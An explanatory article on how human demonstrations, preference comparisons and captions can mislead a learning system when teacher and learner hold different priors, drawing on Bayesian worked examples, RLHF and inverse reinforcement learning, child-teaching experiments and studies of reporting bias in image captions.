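# Reliability of human demonstrations and preference data when teacher and learner hold different priors

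## What does a learner assume about its human teacher?

Human teaching data is reliable to the extent that a machine trained on people's examples, labels and comparisons reaches the conclusion those people intended. Engineers use such data because many tasks are hard to specify exactly. Nobody can write code that defines a good summary or a courteous lane change, but most people can write a passable summary, drive a car, or pick the better of two answers. The person who supplies the data is the teacher, and the system that learns from it is the learner.

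An honest teacher can still mislead a learner, because she chooses what to show and leaves out whatever seems to her too obvious or too much trouble. A learner with different expectations may fill in the gaps differently than she would, even if all the data is true. How wrong the learner ends up depends largely on the assumptions about the teacher that its designers built into it.

### What people supply and how learners use it

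A demonstration is an example of the desired behaviour that a person performs or writes, such as a drive across town or a written answer to a question. A label is a category or score that a person attaches to an item, such as "spam" on an email. Preference data record which of two or more outputs or behaviours a person judged better. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people usually collect comparisons because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. The preferred answer only has to be judged better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer one answer on a five- or eight-point scale, but training commonly reduces this rating to a win or loss.

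In behavioural cloning, the most direct form of imitation, engineers train a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation, to copy the teacher's recorded actions. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states that this method assumes the expert acts optimally and the data reveal the right action for any situation. A policy cloned from a driver therefore picks up her bad habits along with her skill. Copying can also fail because humans and machines often face different tasks and have different actions open to them, as the machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans point out in an essay on what goes wrong when a learner misjudges people. For example, a record of how people drove in the 1930s is a poor guide for a self-driving car.

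Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from the teacher's behaviour. This function is a rule that scores outcomes and represents what the teacher wants. A learner with the right reward function can pursue the same goals by different means, in situations the teacher never encountered. But the data contain actions, not rewards, and a learner can predict actions very well while being wrong about the reward. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach a goal on day 100. A system that infers that the person enjoys boring tasks will predict correctly 99 per cent of the time.

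Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce what people rate highly. Lambert divides it into three steps. Engineers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect preference data and fit a reward model to them, usually a second network that scores each answer. Finally, they adjust the language model by trial and error until its answers score well. The reward model has the same role as the inferred reward function in IRL. As Lambert notes, the two problems are the same at a high level, though the RLHF literature seldom mentions IRL.

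According to Lambert, language models now write most of the example answers used for training because they write better answers than most people can at scale, but leading laboratories still guard human preference data as a competitive asset. The human teacher of a current language model therefore judges answers more often than they write them.

### Bayes' rule for a learner

Suppose a learner is considering several things the teacher might want. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then takes this form:

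P(wish | data) ∝ P(wish) × P(data | wish)

The left side is the learner's belief in a particular wish after seeing the data. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the learner computes the right side for every candidate wish and rescales the results to add up to one. P(wish) is the prior, the probability the learner gave that wish before seeing any data. P(data | wish) is the probability that a teacher with that wish would have produced exactly these data. To compute it, the learner needs a human model, an assumption about how the teacher's wishes and beliefs produce the data she supplies.

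Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats IRL as Bayesian inference, combining prior knowledge with evidence from an expert's actions to assign a probability to every candidate reward function. Recent work such as *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this approach. Large systems rarely do the full calculation because it is usually intractable. Many, including RLHF reward models, instead search for the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. These systems have no explicit prior, but the network's initial weights and the reward functions it fits most easily act as an implicit one.

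### The two standard human models

The most common human model treats whatever the teacher does as a choice among options, in which better options are more probable and mistakes are possible:

P(c | r) = exp(r(c)/T) / Σ exp(r(c′)/T)

Here c is the option the teacher chose, and r(c) is its score under the reward function r. The sum in the denominator runs over every option c′ that she could have chosen, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The temperature T measures how noisy her choices are. At a low temperature she almost always takes the best option, and at a high one she chooses nearly at random. Many papers write β for 1/T and call the formula "Boltzmann-rational". Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, justify the formula as the one that assumes the least about a teacher whose choices are, on average, within some margin of the best.

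*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) describes a learner who knows that walking on the pavement is always fine and must infer whether walking on the grass is too by watching a person walk to a goal. Suppose the pavement route always scores 0, the grass route scores 0 if grass is allowed and −2 if it is forbidden, and the temperature is 1. The teacher then takes the pavement half the time if grass is allowed, and with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88 per cent, if it is forbidden.

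The teacher takes the pavement. A learner that began at 50 per cent for a ban compares 0.5 × 0.88 with 0.5 × 0.5 and ends at 64 per cent. Learners with other priors see the same walk, apply the same human model, and end up elsewhere:

| Prior probability of a ban | After one walk on the pavement | After four walks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 52% |
| 50% | 64% | 91% |
| 90% | 94% | 99% |

A teacher who thinks everybody expects a ban will consider one walk enough to teach it. That is true if the learner shares her expectation, but if the learner initially assigns a ban a 10 per cent probability, the wrong answer is still five times as probable as the right one after one walk.

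More walks bring the three learners to the same conclusion, but that conclusion is reliable only if their model of the human is sound. Suppose the grass is allowed and the teacher keeps to the pavement out of habit. The calculation treats each walk as a fresh choice, so a hundred walks would leave all three learners wrongly certain that the grass is not allowed. Extra data can reduce the effect of a bad prior, but they strengthen the errors caused by a bad human model. The temperature also matters, because a learner that set it at 10, and so assumed the teacher wanders almost at random, would move only from 50 to 52 per cent after the first walk.

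For comparisons, the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, on which most RLHF reward models rest:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The symbols r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. This is the exponential choice formula again, with two options and a temperature of 1, so a two-point gap again means an 88 per cent chance of choosing the higher-scoring answer. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the gap. The comparisons can therefore show that one answer is better than another, but not whether either is good.

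*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats this formula as a local approximation to a complicated process, useful because it gives a simple training objective. The score reflects whatever the raters were responding to in the examples they saw, so if long answers impressed them, length becomes part of the reward. Outsiders can seldom check what the raters were responding to. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected them.

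Jeon and colleagues treat demonstrations and comparisons as two cases of one model. In a comparison the learner knows both options, but in a demonstration it has to guess what else the teacher could have done, and a wrong guess can make its inference unreliable. Less obvious signals can be read the same way. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats pressing a robot's emergency stop as choosing the halted path over the one the robot was about to follow.

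### Common ground and teaching on purpose

Neither formula has any term for what the teacher thinks about the learner. People who talk to each other attend to this all the time, and the psychologist Herbert Clark has spent decades studying how. Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*, uses that term for everything the members of a group take themselves to share, whether they know it, believe it, perceive it or merely assume it. In Clark's example, Ken and Maggy agree to meet at the British Museum at noon. It is not enough that each happens to expect this. Each must also take it that they both expect it and that they both know as much. In short, common ground is what teacher and learner both know or assume, and each takes the other to know or assume. (Stricter definitions come with the question of how much of it reliable data require.)

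Some common ground is personal and comes from experiences people have had together. The rest is communal and comes from belonging to the same group. Two paediatricians who have never met can assume they share much medical knowledge once each knows the other's profession. People act on their own estimate of what they share, and that estimate can be wrong without anyone noticing. Clark's earlier chapter *Common ground* (1996) describes a father and son looking at a shell on a beach. The father assumes they both think it is a snail shell, while the son assumes they both think it is a conch. They discover the mistake only when the father later mentions the snail shell and the son asks, "What snail shell?"

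Conversation is full of such repairs, but Clark observes that a newspaper reporter gets none and has to imagine the readers and guess what they know. Someone who fills a dataset with labels or demonstrations is in the same position, with a less familiar audience. Clark argues that chatbots have no biography and belong to no profession or town, so the only community an English-speaking chatbot shares with its users is that of English speakers. That may understate how much specialist knowledge current models hold, but it fairly describes the teacher's difficulty, since she has none of the usual cues about a listener.

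Milli and Dragan call a person literal if she simply does the task, and pedagogic if she chooses her actions to inform the learner. When grass is allowed, their literal walker is equally likely to take either route, while their pedagogic walker always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. If a learner assumes its teacher is pedagogic and sees her take the pavement, it becomes certain that grass is banned, whether its prior was 10 per cent or 90 per cent, because she would have crossed the grass if it were allowed. But if she was a literal walker and grass was allowed, she had an even chance of taking the pavement, and the learner is certain of something false. A separate theorem and experiments address whether a learner should take this risk.

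### Four ways in which teacher and learner can differ

Teacher and learner have different priors, as in the table above, when they disagree about which answer is likely before any data arrive. This difference matters as much for ratings as for demonstrations. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists "idiosyncratic priors" first among the reasons human judges could introduce systematic error into a training signal, ahead of limited attention, cognitive biases, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots. Errors caused by an expectation that most raters share are systematic, so they don't cancel out over many ratings as random slips tend to.

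When teacher and learner disagree about how the data were chosen, the error is in the learner's model of the human, not in its prior. The learner may mistake a literal teacher for a pedagogic one, or the reverse. It may also be wrong about the teacher's options. Steinhardt and Evans warn that if the learner thinks she could have done something that was impossible for her, it may conclude that she places a high value on not doing it.

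A learner also makes assumptions about what its teacher believes about the world. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes she knew it was closed will wrongly infer that she wanted something other than a drink, perhaps the walk. It can reliably infer what she wanted from her behaviour only if it allows for her being mistaken.

Finally, the teacher may misjudge what the learner can do or see. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a rater comparing two routes for a self-driving car, a short one along the edge of a cliff and a longer one well away from it. The short route is better for a car that drives perfectly, so a rater who expects perfect driving will prefer it. If the car learns from that preference but drives slightly worse than she expected, it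 can go over the edge. The rater was sincere and was right about the roads and what she wanted, but she overestimated how well the car would drive.

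## How can a true example lead to a false conclusion?

Suppose a household robot has to learn which cups to wash. Eight cups stand by the sink, and two are marked. The teacher wants the robot to wash only the marked cups, but the robot thinks she may want it to wash them all. She takes the nearest cup, which happens to be marked, washes it and stops. The example is true, because that cup does need washing, but it fits both rules.

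She could have gone on to the next cup, which was unmarked, and deliberately left it standing. That would have made clear which rule applies, but it takes time and effort, and she thinks it is unnecessary. She gives the marked-only rule a probability of 80 per cent and believes the robot does too. The robot actually gives it 20 per cent. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) The robot's conclusion now depends on how it thinks she chose her example.

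### Three readings of one washed cup

The calculation is easiest in odds. A 20 per cent probability that the marked-only rule is right means odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of this example if the marked-only rule is right divided by its probability if the all-cups rule is right.

The robot may assume the teacher took whichever cup was nearest. She would have washed that cup under either rule, so the ratio is 1 and the robot's belief stays at 20 per cent. According to lecture material from the Centre for Language Evolution (2021), Tenenbaum and Griffiths called this approach "weak Bayes" because the learner checks only whether the example is consistent with each rule.

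The robot may instead assume that she drew a cup at random from those that need washing. If only the marked cups need it, she was certain to draw a marked one. If all eight do, the chance was 2 in 8. The likelihood ratio is therefore 4, which raises the odds that only the marked cups need washing from 1:4 to 1:1, and the robot's belief that this is so to 50 per cent.

Under the size principle, a rule that covers fewer things makes each of them a more probable draw. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) use this principle in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* to explain how people learn a word from a few examples. If a rule covers k things, the probability of drawing any particular n examples is (1/k)ⁿ, so the narrower rule's advantage grows with every example that fits it. Spencer, Perone and colleagues illustrate this with a learner who hears the word "fep" four times, always for a white dog with black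 spots. If "fep" meant any dog, four Dalmatians in a row would be a suspicious coincidence.

A more sophisticated robot, called a pragmatic learner, assumes that its teacher is pedagogic and so also draws conclusions from what she did not show. The robot here also assumes that she dislikes effort. Such a teacher gives the data that takes the least effort to provide and that she thinks will be enough, much as people who caption photographs leave out what they expect the reader to assume. Data is "enough" if a robot taking it at face value would end up favouring the right rule. To predict what the teacher would do, the robot needs to know what she thinks it already believes, and it assumes that she knows its prior.

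If she wanted to teach the marked-only rule to a robot that gave it 20 per cent, one washed cup would not be enough, and her best choice would be to go on to the unmarked cup. If she wanted to teach the all-cups rule, the robot would already favour it at 80 per cent, and she could stop. The robot assumes that she follows her best choice 95 per cent of the time. The probability of the short demonstration is then 5 per cent under the marked-only rule and 95 per cent under the all-cups rule:

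P(marked only | short demonstration) = (0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.01 / 0.77 ≈ 1.3%

If teacher and robot had both started at 80 per cent, her best choices would have been reversed. One cup would have been enough to teach the marked-only rule, and she would have needed a second only for the all-cups rule. The same calculation then gives 0.76 / 0.77, or 98.7 per cent.

| How the robot thinks she chose the cup | Probability of the example if only marked cups need washing | Probability if all cups do | Belief in the true rule, from a prior of 20% | From a prior of 80% |
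|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took the nearest one | 1 | 1 | 20% | 80% |
| Drew at random from the cups to be washed | 1 | 0.25 | 50% | 94% |
| Minimised cost for a robot known to start at 20% | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.3% | – |
| Minimised cost for a robot known to start at 80% | 0.95 | 0.05 | – | 98.7% |

### Why the most sophisticated reading does worst

The pragmatic robot correctly assumes that its teacher chose the example to inform it, wanted to save effort, and would have shown more if she had thought it necessary. Its only mistake is to conclude that she showed nothing about the unmarked cup because she was content with what it already believed, when she did not know what it believed.

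The prior enters this calculation twice, first as the robot's own belief about the cups and then as its assumption about what the teacher expects of it. The second use causes most of the error because it determines whether the short demonstration multiplies or divides the odds by 19. The two simpler readings ignore the teacher's expectations, so a wrong assumption about those expectations doesn't affect them.

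The difference in priors would do little harm here if the robot knew about it. Suppose the robot still gave the marked-only rule a 20 per cent chance but knew that the teacher assumed 80. It would recognize that she would stop early if she wanted only marked cups washed, and its belief in the rule would rise to 83 per cent. A robot unsure of what she assumed could weigh both possibilities, and its belief would fall somewhere in between.

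The robot's confidence in its teacher makes the error worse. If it assumed that she made her best choice only 75 per cent of the time, it would end at 7.7 per cent instead of 1.3 per cent. Repetition also makes the error worse, as it did with the walker who kept to the pavement out of habit. If the teacher again washes one marked cup the next day, from a fresh set of eight, the robot that assumes random draws reaches 80 per cent, while the pragmatic robot falls below 0.1 per cent.

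The teacher did not choose the cup at random, so the random-draw reading is no more accurate about her. It helps because the true rule happens to be the narrower one. If she had wanted every cup washed and had stopped after the same marked cup, the size principle would have lowered the robot's belief in the true rule from 80 per cent to 50 per cent.

Researchers have worked out a general version of the pragmatic calculation. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, define it by two equations, each of which depends on the other:

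P_L(h | d) ∝ P_T(d | h) × P_L(h)

P_T(d | h) ∝ P_L(h | d) × P_T(d)

Here h is what the teacher wants to convey and d is the data she might give. In the first line, the learner applies Bayes' rule with the prior P_L(h). In the second, the teacher favours data that would lead the learner to h, weighted by P_T(d), her initial inclination to give those data. A demonstration that takes a lot of effort could have a low weight. To solve the equations, one starts with a rough guess at how the teacher chooses, works out the learner's conclusions, uses them to revise the teacher's choices, and repeats until nothing changes. The method assumes that the teacher knows the learner's prior, because her choices depend on the learner's conclusions, which depend on that prior.

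Yang and colleagues also use a Transmission Index to measure how well a teacher and learner are matched. It is the probability that the learner correctly infers what the teacher meant, averaged over everything she might have meant. The index ranges from 0, if the learner is always wrong, to 1, if the learner is always right. In the cups example, with the two rules weighted equally, the index is 0.97 when a cost-minimising teacher and a pragmatic robot share a prior. It falls to 0.53 when the teacher assumes 80 per cent and the robot assumes 20. A robot that took the same teacher's examples at face value would score about 0.61, so in this case reading less into them is safer.

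### How people choose what to show

The cup example assumes that teachers take time and effort into account and adjust to what they think the learner knows. Experiments with children suggest that people do both from an early age.

Bridgers, Jara-Ettinger and Gweon let five- to seven-year-olds explore two toys and then asked which one they wanted to teach to a friend. According to Stanford News' *Young children have intuitions of great teachers, Stanford researchers find* (2019), the toys differed in how much fun they were, how hard they were to work, or both. Children generally found an orb that gave off coloured lights more interesting than a toy that played music, and a toy with more buttons to press in combination was harder to learn. Across six conditions, the children tended to teach toys that were more fun and toys that were harder to work out alone. These choices fitted a computational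 model that maximises the learner's reward and minimises the learner's effort. The team's earlier conference paper, *Children consider others’ expected costs and rewards when deciding what to teach*, reported the same pattern.

These children left out whatever they thought the friend could easily discover. That is sensible if they judge the friend correctly, but a teacher who misjudges what is obvious will leave out what the learner needs. Two of the older children did the opposite, leaving the harder toy for the friend to explore so that the friend could have the satisfaction of solving it.

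The burden in that study fell on the learner, but in the experiment closest to the cup example it fell on the teacher. Gweon, Shafto and Schulz (2018), in *Development of Children’s Sensitivity to Overinformativeness in Learning and Teaching*, gave children toys with 20 identical buttons, only three of which played music. Someone new to such a toy would expect every button to work, so a teacher who pressed only the three musical buttons would mislead them, even though every press would be a true example. Pressing all 20 would show which buttons work but take much longer.

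Each child explored four of these toys and then had to show one to an Elmo puppet that supposedly spoke no English, so the child could not explain the toy in words. For half the children, Elmo had watched them explore the other three toys and had heard how many buttons worked. For the rest, Elmo arrived only afterwards. Among the 40 five- and six-year-olds, 70 per cent pressed all 20 buttons for the Elmo that arrived afterwards, against 25 per cent for the Elmo that had watched. The average number of presses was 16.6 for the Elmo that arrived afterwards and 9.6 for the one that had watched. Among the 40 four-year-olds, 40 per cent pressed every button in either case.

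Most of the older children therefore shortened the lesson only when they had good reason to think it would still work. But a minority gave the newcomer a partial demonstration, even after allowing for two children who accidentally skipped one button. In a separate experiment, Gweon and colleagues asked 184 children whether they would rather learn from a toymaker who pressed every button or one who pressed only the three that worked. When the toymakers' pupils were new to the toys, 38 per cent still chose the shorter lesson. The researchers suggest that some of these children were impatient, and that others had a "curse of knowledge", meaning that they knew the answer and failed to see that someone else would not. The teacher in the cup example makes the same mistake.

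Teachers make similar mistakes when the choice is simpler. In *Controlling the message*, preschoolers picked two blocks to teach either a rule that covered all the blocks or one that covered only the red ones. Of the 32 who were trying to teach the correct rule, 20 chose the best pair, far more than chance would produce, but six chose a pair suited to teaching the wrong rule.

### How people read what they are shown

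Learners consider how an example was chosen. *Sampling assumptions*, a chapter on learning from data, describes Xu and Tenenbaum's test of this. Learners saw three blue circles, each labelled a "wug". For some, a knowledgeable teacher had picked all three. For others, the teacher had picked one, and a child who probably did not know the word had picked the other two. People who saw the teacher's selection were more inclined to think that "wug" meant only the blue ones. Lewis and Frank repeated the study in five experiments, four online and one in person, and also found that learners generalise more narrowly from a knowledgeable teacher's examples, though the effect was smaller than in the original.

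In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (2011), Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues tested whether children learn from what a teacher leaves out as well as from what the teacher includes. They built a toy out of coloured pipes that had four hidden functions. It could squeak, light up, play notes and show a reversed reflection. They tried it on 85 preschoolers, mostly four- and five-year-olds, at a science museum.

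The experimenter told 25 of the children that she would show them how her toy worked, then pulled a tube twice to make it squeak. Another 20 saw the same lesson, but she stopped immediately afterwards, saying she had forgotten to write something down. A third group of 20 saw her pretend to have just found the toy and to make it squeak by accident. The last 20 saw no demonstration. She then encouraged every child to play with the toy and find out how it worked.

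| Average per child | Full lesson | Interrupted lesson | Apparent accident | No demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent playing | 119 s | 180 s | 133 s | 206 s |
| Different kinds of action tried | 4.0 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| Share of playing time spent on the squeaker | 68% | 53% | 38% | – |
| Other functions found, out of three | 0.72 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.15 |

Children who had the full lesson explored less and found fewer of the other functions than the rest, and these differences were statistically significant on every measure. Bonawitz and colleagues explain this as a rational inference. A helpful teacher who knows the toy would show everything interesting it does, so a function she doesn't show probably isn't there. The inference fails if she was interrupted or knew no more than the child, and in both cases the children kept exploring. The taught children's conclusion was false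 only because the experimenter had held back three functions.

A learner takes a teacher's silence as confirmation of what it already expected, as the pragmatic robot does with the unmarked cups. The same silence can therefore lead to different conclusions. Few people expect a piece of pipe to do anything, so a teacher's silence about it suggests that it does nothing. But most people expect a button to work, so silence about the other 17 buttons on Gweon's toy would suggest to a newcomer that they work as well.

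In their second experiment, Bonawitz and colleagues reasoned that a teacher fits her lesson to her pupil's prior beliefs, so someone who overhears it should draw conclusions from what it leaves out only if their own beliefs are similar. Sixty-four preschoolers either received the squeaker lesson themselves, overheard it given to another child, overheard it given to their own parent, or watched the experimenter squeak the toy for her own amusement. Children who were taught directly then found an average of 0.50 other functions, and those who overheard another child being taught found 0.75. Those who overheard their parent being taught found 1.31, and those who watched the experimenter play found 1.00. Children thus seem to treat a lesson for another child as if it were meant for them, but not a lesson for an adult.

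Bonawitz and colleagues concede that the children may have paid less attention when the pupil was their parent, but note that children learned to work the squeaker equally well whether the pupil was a child or an adult. If the researchers are right, preschoolers consider whether a lesson was designed for someone who shares their beliefs, which the pragmatic robot never does.

Later work supports the main finding but narrows it. Gweon and Asaba (2018) report that toddlers, and children in cultures where explicit teaching is rare, make the same inference from a single demonstrated function. Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, tested 148 Hungarian preschoolers with a different four-function toy. Some watched an adult demonstrate a function and say that this was how to play with the toy. Others found a function on their own and then heard the adult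 say the same thing.

Children who watched the demonstration tried 4.4 kinds of action afterwards on average, and those who made their own discovery tried 5.8. Only the demonstration group explored significantly less than children who had received no instruction. The demonstration group also found fewer other functions than the uninstructed children, though a comparison with the other three instructed groups fell just short of the study's threshold for significance. The pedagogic account predicts this pattern, because an adult who comments on a child's own discovery hasn't chosen what to show, so the child can infer little from her silence about other functions. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a separate analysis found that teaching remarks reduced the variety of children's actions overall.

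### Assuming that people choose their words

In *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposes that machines should interpret people this way too. A "communication prior" is the assumption that someone chose their words to get something across. An AI with this prior would treat an instruction as evidence of what the person wants instead of following it to the letter.

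In Wentworth's example game, Alice has a red triangle, a blue square or a red circle and wants Bob to know which. She can send only one of three messages: that her object is round, that it is red, or "This is not a pipe." Bob starts with equal probabilities for the three objects. If he takes the message literally, "round" identifies the circle, "red" leaves the circle and the triangle with a probability of one half each, and the pipe message leaves all three objects at one third.

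Bob then considers which message would have served Alice best. If she had meant the circle, she would have said "round", so "red" must mean the triangle. She also had a better message for each red object than the one about the pipe, so the pipe message must mean the square. Each message now identifies one object, and repeating the reasoning changes nothing.

The game makes communication look less dependent on shared priors than it usually is. Bob would reach the same answers from any starting probabilities that ruled nothing out, because the best message for each object doesn't depend on what he expects. The players must share only the list of messages and the knowledge that Alice is choosing the most informative one. But all her messages take the same effort. If saying "round" took extra effort, the game would work like the cup example. Alice, holding the circle, might settle for "red" if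 she thought Bob already expected the circle. If Bob was in fact expecting the triangle and thought she knew that, hearing "red" would make him even surer that she had the triangle.

In Wentworth's proposal, a real AI would not treat people as ideal players, because people do not reliably think through many layers of implication. It would need a realistic model of how people choose their words, including how they expect the AI to interpret those words. The model could contain mistakes, but the AI might be able to correct them, along with errors in its own source code, by treating both the model and the code as further messages about what its designers intended. If everything started out close enough to the truth, the system would converge on what people meant. Wentworth calls the set of good enough starting points a "basin of convergence".

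Wentworth says the proposal leaves most of the alignment problem unsolved. The AI would still need a good enough model of a human and some way of identifying human values. Making every assumption open to revision also has a drawback, discussed beneath the essay, because a system starting outside the basin has no fixed assumption to fall back on.

Wentworth asks how sensitive the result would be to errors in different parts of the human model, and suggests studying this in toy examples. In the cup example, the result is highly sensitive to the assumption that teacher and robot share priors. A pragmatic robot that gives the marked-only rule 51 per cent, and assumes that the teacher knows this, will take the short demonstration as confirmation and end at 95 per cent. One that starts at 49 per cent will end at 5 per cent. Both robots see the same cup, but their priors fall on opposite sides of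 the threshold at which they expect the teacher to have shown more. If the teacher weighed effort against clarity more gradually, the threshold would be less sharp, but the robot would still need to know roughly where it was, and it can't learn that from one washed cup.

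## What do people leave out when they describe or label?

Like the teacher in the cup example, people who write for other people routinely leave things out, and machines learn from billions of their sentences. Writers tend to mention what is unusual, or what will be useful to a reader like themselves, and to skip what such a reader already knows. How often people state a fact is therefore a poor guide to how often it is true. Researchers call this mismatch reporting bias.

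*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) sets out the problem for machine learning. Many programs at the time gathered general knowledge from text and assumed that claims that appeared more often were more likely to be true. The paper reports that "murdered" occurred 2,843,529 times and "breathed" 725,034 times in about a trillion words of web text collected around 2006. A program that treated these counts as real-world frequencies would infer that people murder about four times as often as they breathe.

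A single correction factor would not fix such counts, because the distortion varies by topic. In the United States in 2006, motorcycles crashed 101,474 times and aeroplanes 83 times, yet plane crashes appear in the web text more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes. Rarity explains only part of this difference. Gordon and Van Durme suggest that people also report what they care about even when it is unsurprising, and ignore unusual but trivial facts, such as a scratch on someone's left arm.

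### Why people leave out the obvious

The usual explanation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that people in conversation expect each other to cooperate. His *Logic and Conversation* (1975) proposes a two-part maxim of quantity: speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more. Grice had doubts about the second part, since extra information might only waste time. But it can also mislead, because a listener may assume it was included for a reason. For example, a shopper who hears that a stall sells "yellow bananas" may suspect that something is wrong with the bananas sold elsewhere.

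The maxim applies to actions as well as words. In one of Grice's examples, someone mending a car needs four screws and expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. A demonstration can therefore be incomplete for the same reason as a description.

How much information a person needs to give depends on the purpose of the exchange and on who is listening. A captioner is probably writing for a human reader, who knows what colour bananas are, but a model in training may not know this. People who write example answers for a language model can make the same mistake by relying on knowledge the model lacks.

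Some of what people omit can still be inferred from what they say. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that a person has two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. Gordon and Van Durme recommend mining such sentences for common knowledge, though they doubt any one method will recover all of it.

Another approach is to give the learner a better human model, one that allows for omission. Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015), in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, tried this with COCO, a collection of everyday photographs that has both captions and a separate record of the objects in each picture. Captioners mentioned the most under-reported object only about half as often as it appeared. A network trained on the captions in the ordinary way learns to predict what people mention, which is different from what is there. Misra and colleagues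 therefore split the prediction in two:

P(mentioned) = P(mentioned | present) × P(present) + P(mentioned | absent) × P(absent)

All four probabilities depend on the image. One part of the network estimates whether the object is present, another estimates whether a person would mention it, and only the combined result has to match the captions.

For example, suppose that 10 per cent of street photographs contain a bicycle, and that captioners mention half of these bicycles and never mention one that isn't there. If a caption mentions no bicycle, the chance that the picture contains one falls from 10 per cent to 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5 per cent. A learner that assumes captions mention every bicycle would put the chance at zero.

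Misra and colleagues found that the split improved predictions of the captions themselves and doubled the performance of an ordinary classifier on photographs tagged by Flickr users. But the method works only if people mention a thing often enough for the network to learn what it looks like. Colour meets this condition because people seldom call a banana yellow, but they do call a scooter yellow, and the colour looks much the same on both.

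### What captions almost never contain

In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) identify four kinds of information that captioners tend to omit: position, number, order in time and negation. They predicted these omissions using Grice's maxims and related work in pragmatics, the study of how context shapes what people say and mean, then checked the prediction against data.

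A captioner who sees a cat to the left of a dog will usually write "a cat and a dog". Adding "left of" would suggest that the arrangement matters, and readers would have to guess whether it meant the viewer's left or the dog's. Captions seldom describe what happens next, either because it is obvious, as when a boy has just thrown a ball, or because the photograph gives too little evidence. A captioner may write "a group of cats" instead of "six cats" because the exact number requires counting and few readers want it. Captioners also have no reason to mention that a picture of a cat and a dog contains no parrots.

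To measure how rare such statements are, Kamath and colleagues searched for words such as "left of", "before", "not" and the numbers from two to ten. They then read 100 matches of each kind from each collection and discarded false ones, such as "jeans under $25". The largest collection, LAION-2B, has about two billion images with the descriptions that accompanied them on the web. About 0.1 per cent of those descriptions stated a spatial position, while 3.2 per cent contain the word "black".

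Kamath and colleagues also tested models on multiple-choice questions about each kind of information. OpenCLIP, an open version of OpenAI's CLIP, was trained only on LAION. It is a contrastive model, which learns by matching each image in a batch to its caption. Molmo is a generative model, which answers questions about an image in words. Human performance was 100 per cent for every kind of information.

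| Kind of information | Share of LAION-2B captions | OpenCLIP scores, five model sizes | Share of Molmo's training text | Molmo 7B-D score | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.1% | 26.0–30.6% | 2.2% | 87.6% | 25% |
| Number | 1.7% | 43.4–64.1% | 16.8% | 83.8% | 11.1% |
| Negation | 0.1% | 11.5–13.2% | 3.2% | 41.3% | 25% |
| Order in time | 0.2% | 52.0–59.0% | 0.3% | 80.5% | 50% |

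OpenCLIP did little better than chance on position and time, and much worse than chance on negation. Each negation question offers four captions of the form "a photo of a cup that is not red", and only one names a property the object lacks. A model that ignores "not" will pick a caption naming a property the object has, which is always wrong, so it scores below chance. OpenCLIP did best on number, the most common of these four categories in its training data. But the counting pictures originally came from LAION, so it may have trained on some of them.

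Molmo's scores mostly fit the explanation too, since its training text contains more statements about position, number and negation. The exception is time, where Molmo scored more than 20 points higher than any OpenCLIP model even though statements about time are about as rare in its data as in LAION. Molmo builds on a language model already trained on large amounts of text, which may explain more of the gap than the captions do.

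OpenAI's o1, one of the commercial systems tested, scored 97 per cent or more on position and time but only 64.7 per cent on negation, which was still the highest negation score of any model tested. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores don't show what current systems can do. They are more useful as evidence about the effects of training data, at least for models whose data are public.

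### Why more captions don't help

If people everywhere leave out the same things, a larger collection of their captions will have the same gaps. Kamath and colleagues tested this on 32 OpenCLIP models of different sizes, trained on 80 million, 400 million or two billion captioned images. On ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test, errors fell steeply as models and data grew. On position and time, the larger models did no better than the smaller ones. The error rate on negation stayed near 87 per cent. Counting improved, but so slowly that matching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more computing power.

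Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that these trends might not hold at larger scales. The trends also come only from contrastive models. When the generative model LLaVA-1.5 grew from 7 billion to 13 billion parameters, its score on position rose from 37.6 to 61.7 per cent, though its other scores barely rose or fell.

Adding captions from other languages did not fill the gaps either. An OpenCLIP model whose training data included translated captions did worse than its English-only counterpart on position, number and time, and slightly better on negation. Kamath and colleagues conclude that speakers of all languages omit these things, but one model is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

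### Asking for what is missing

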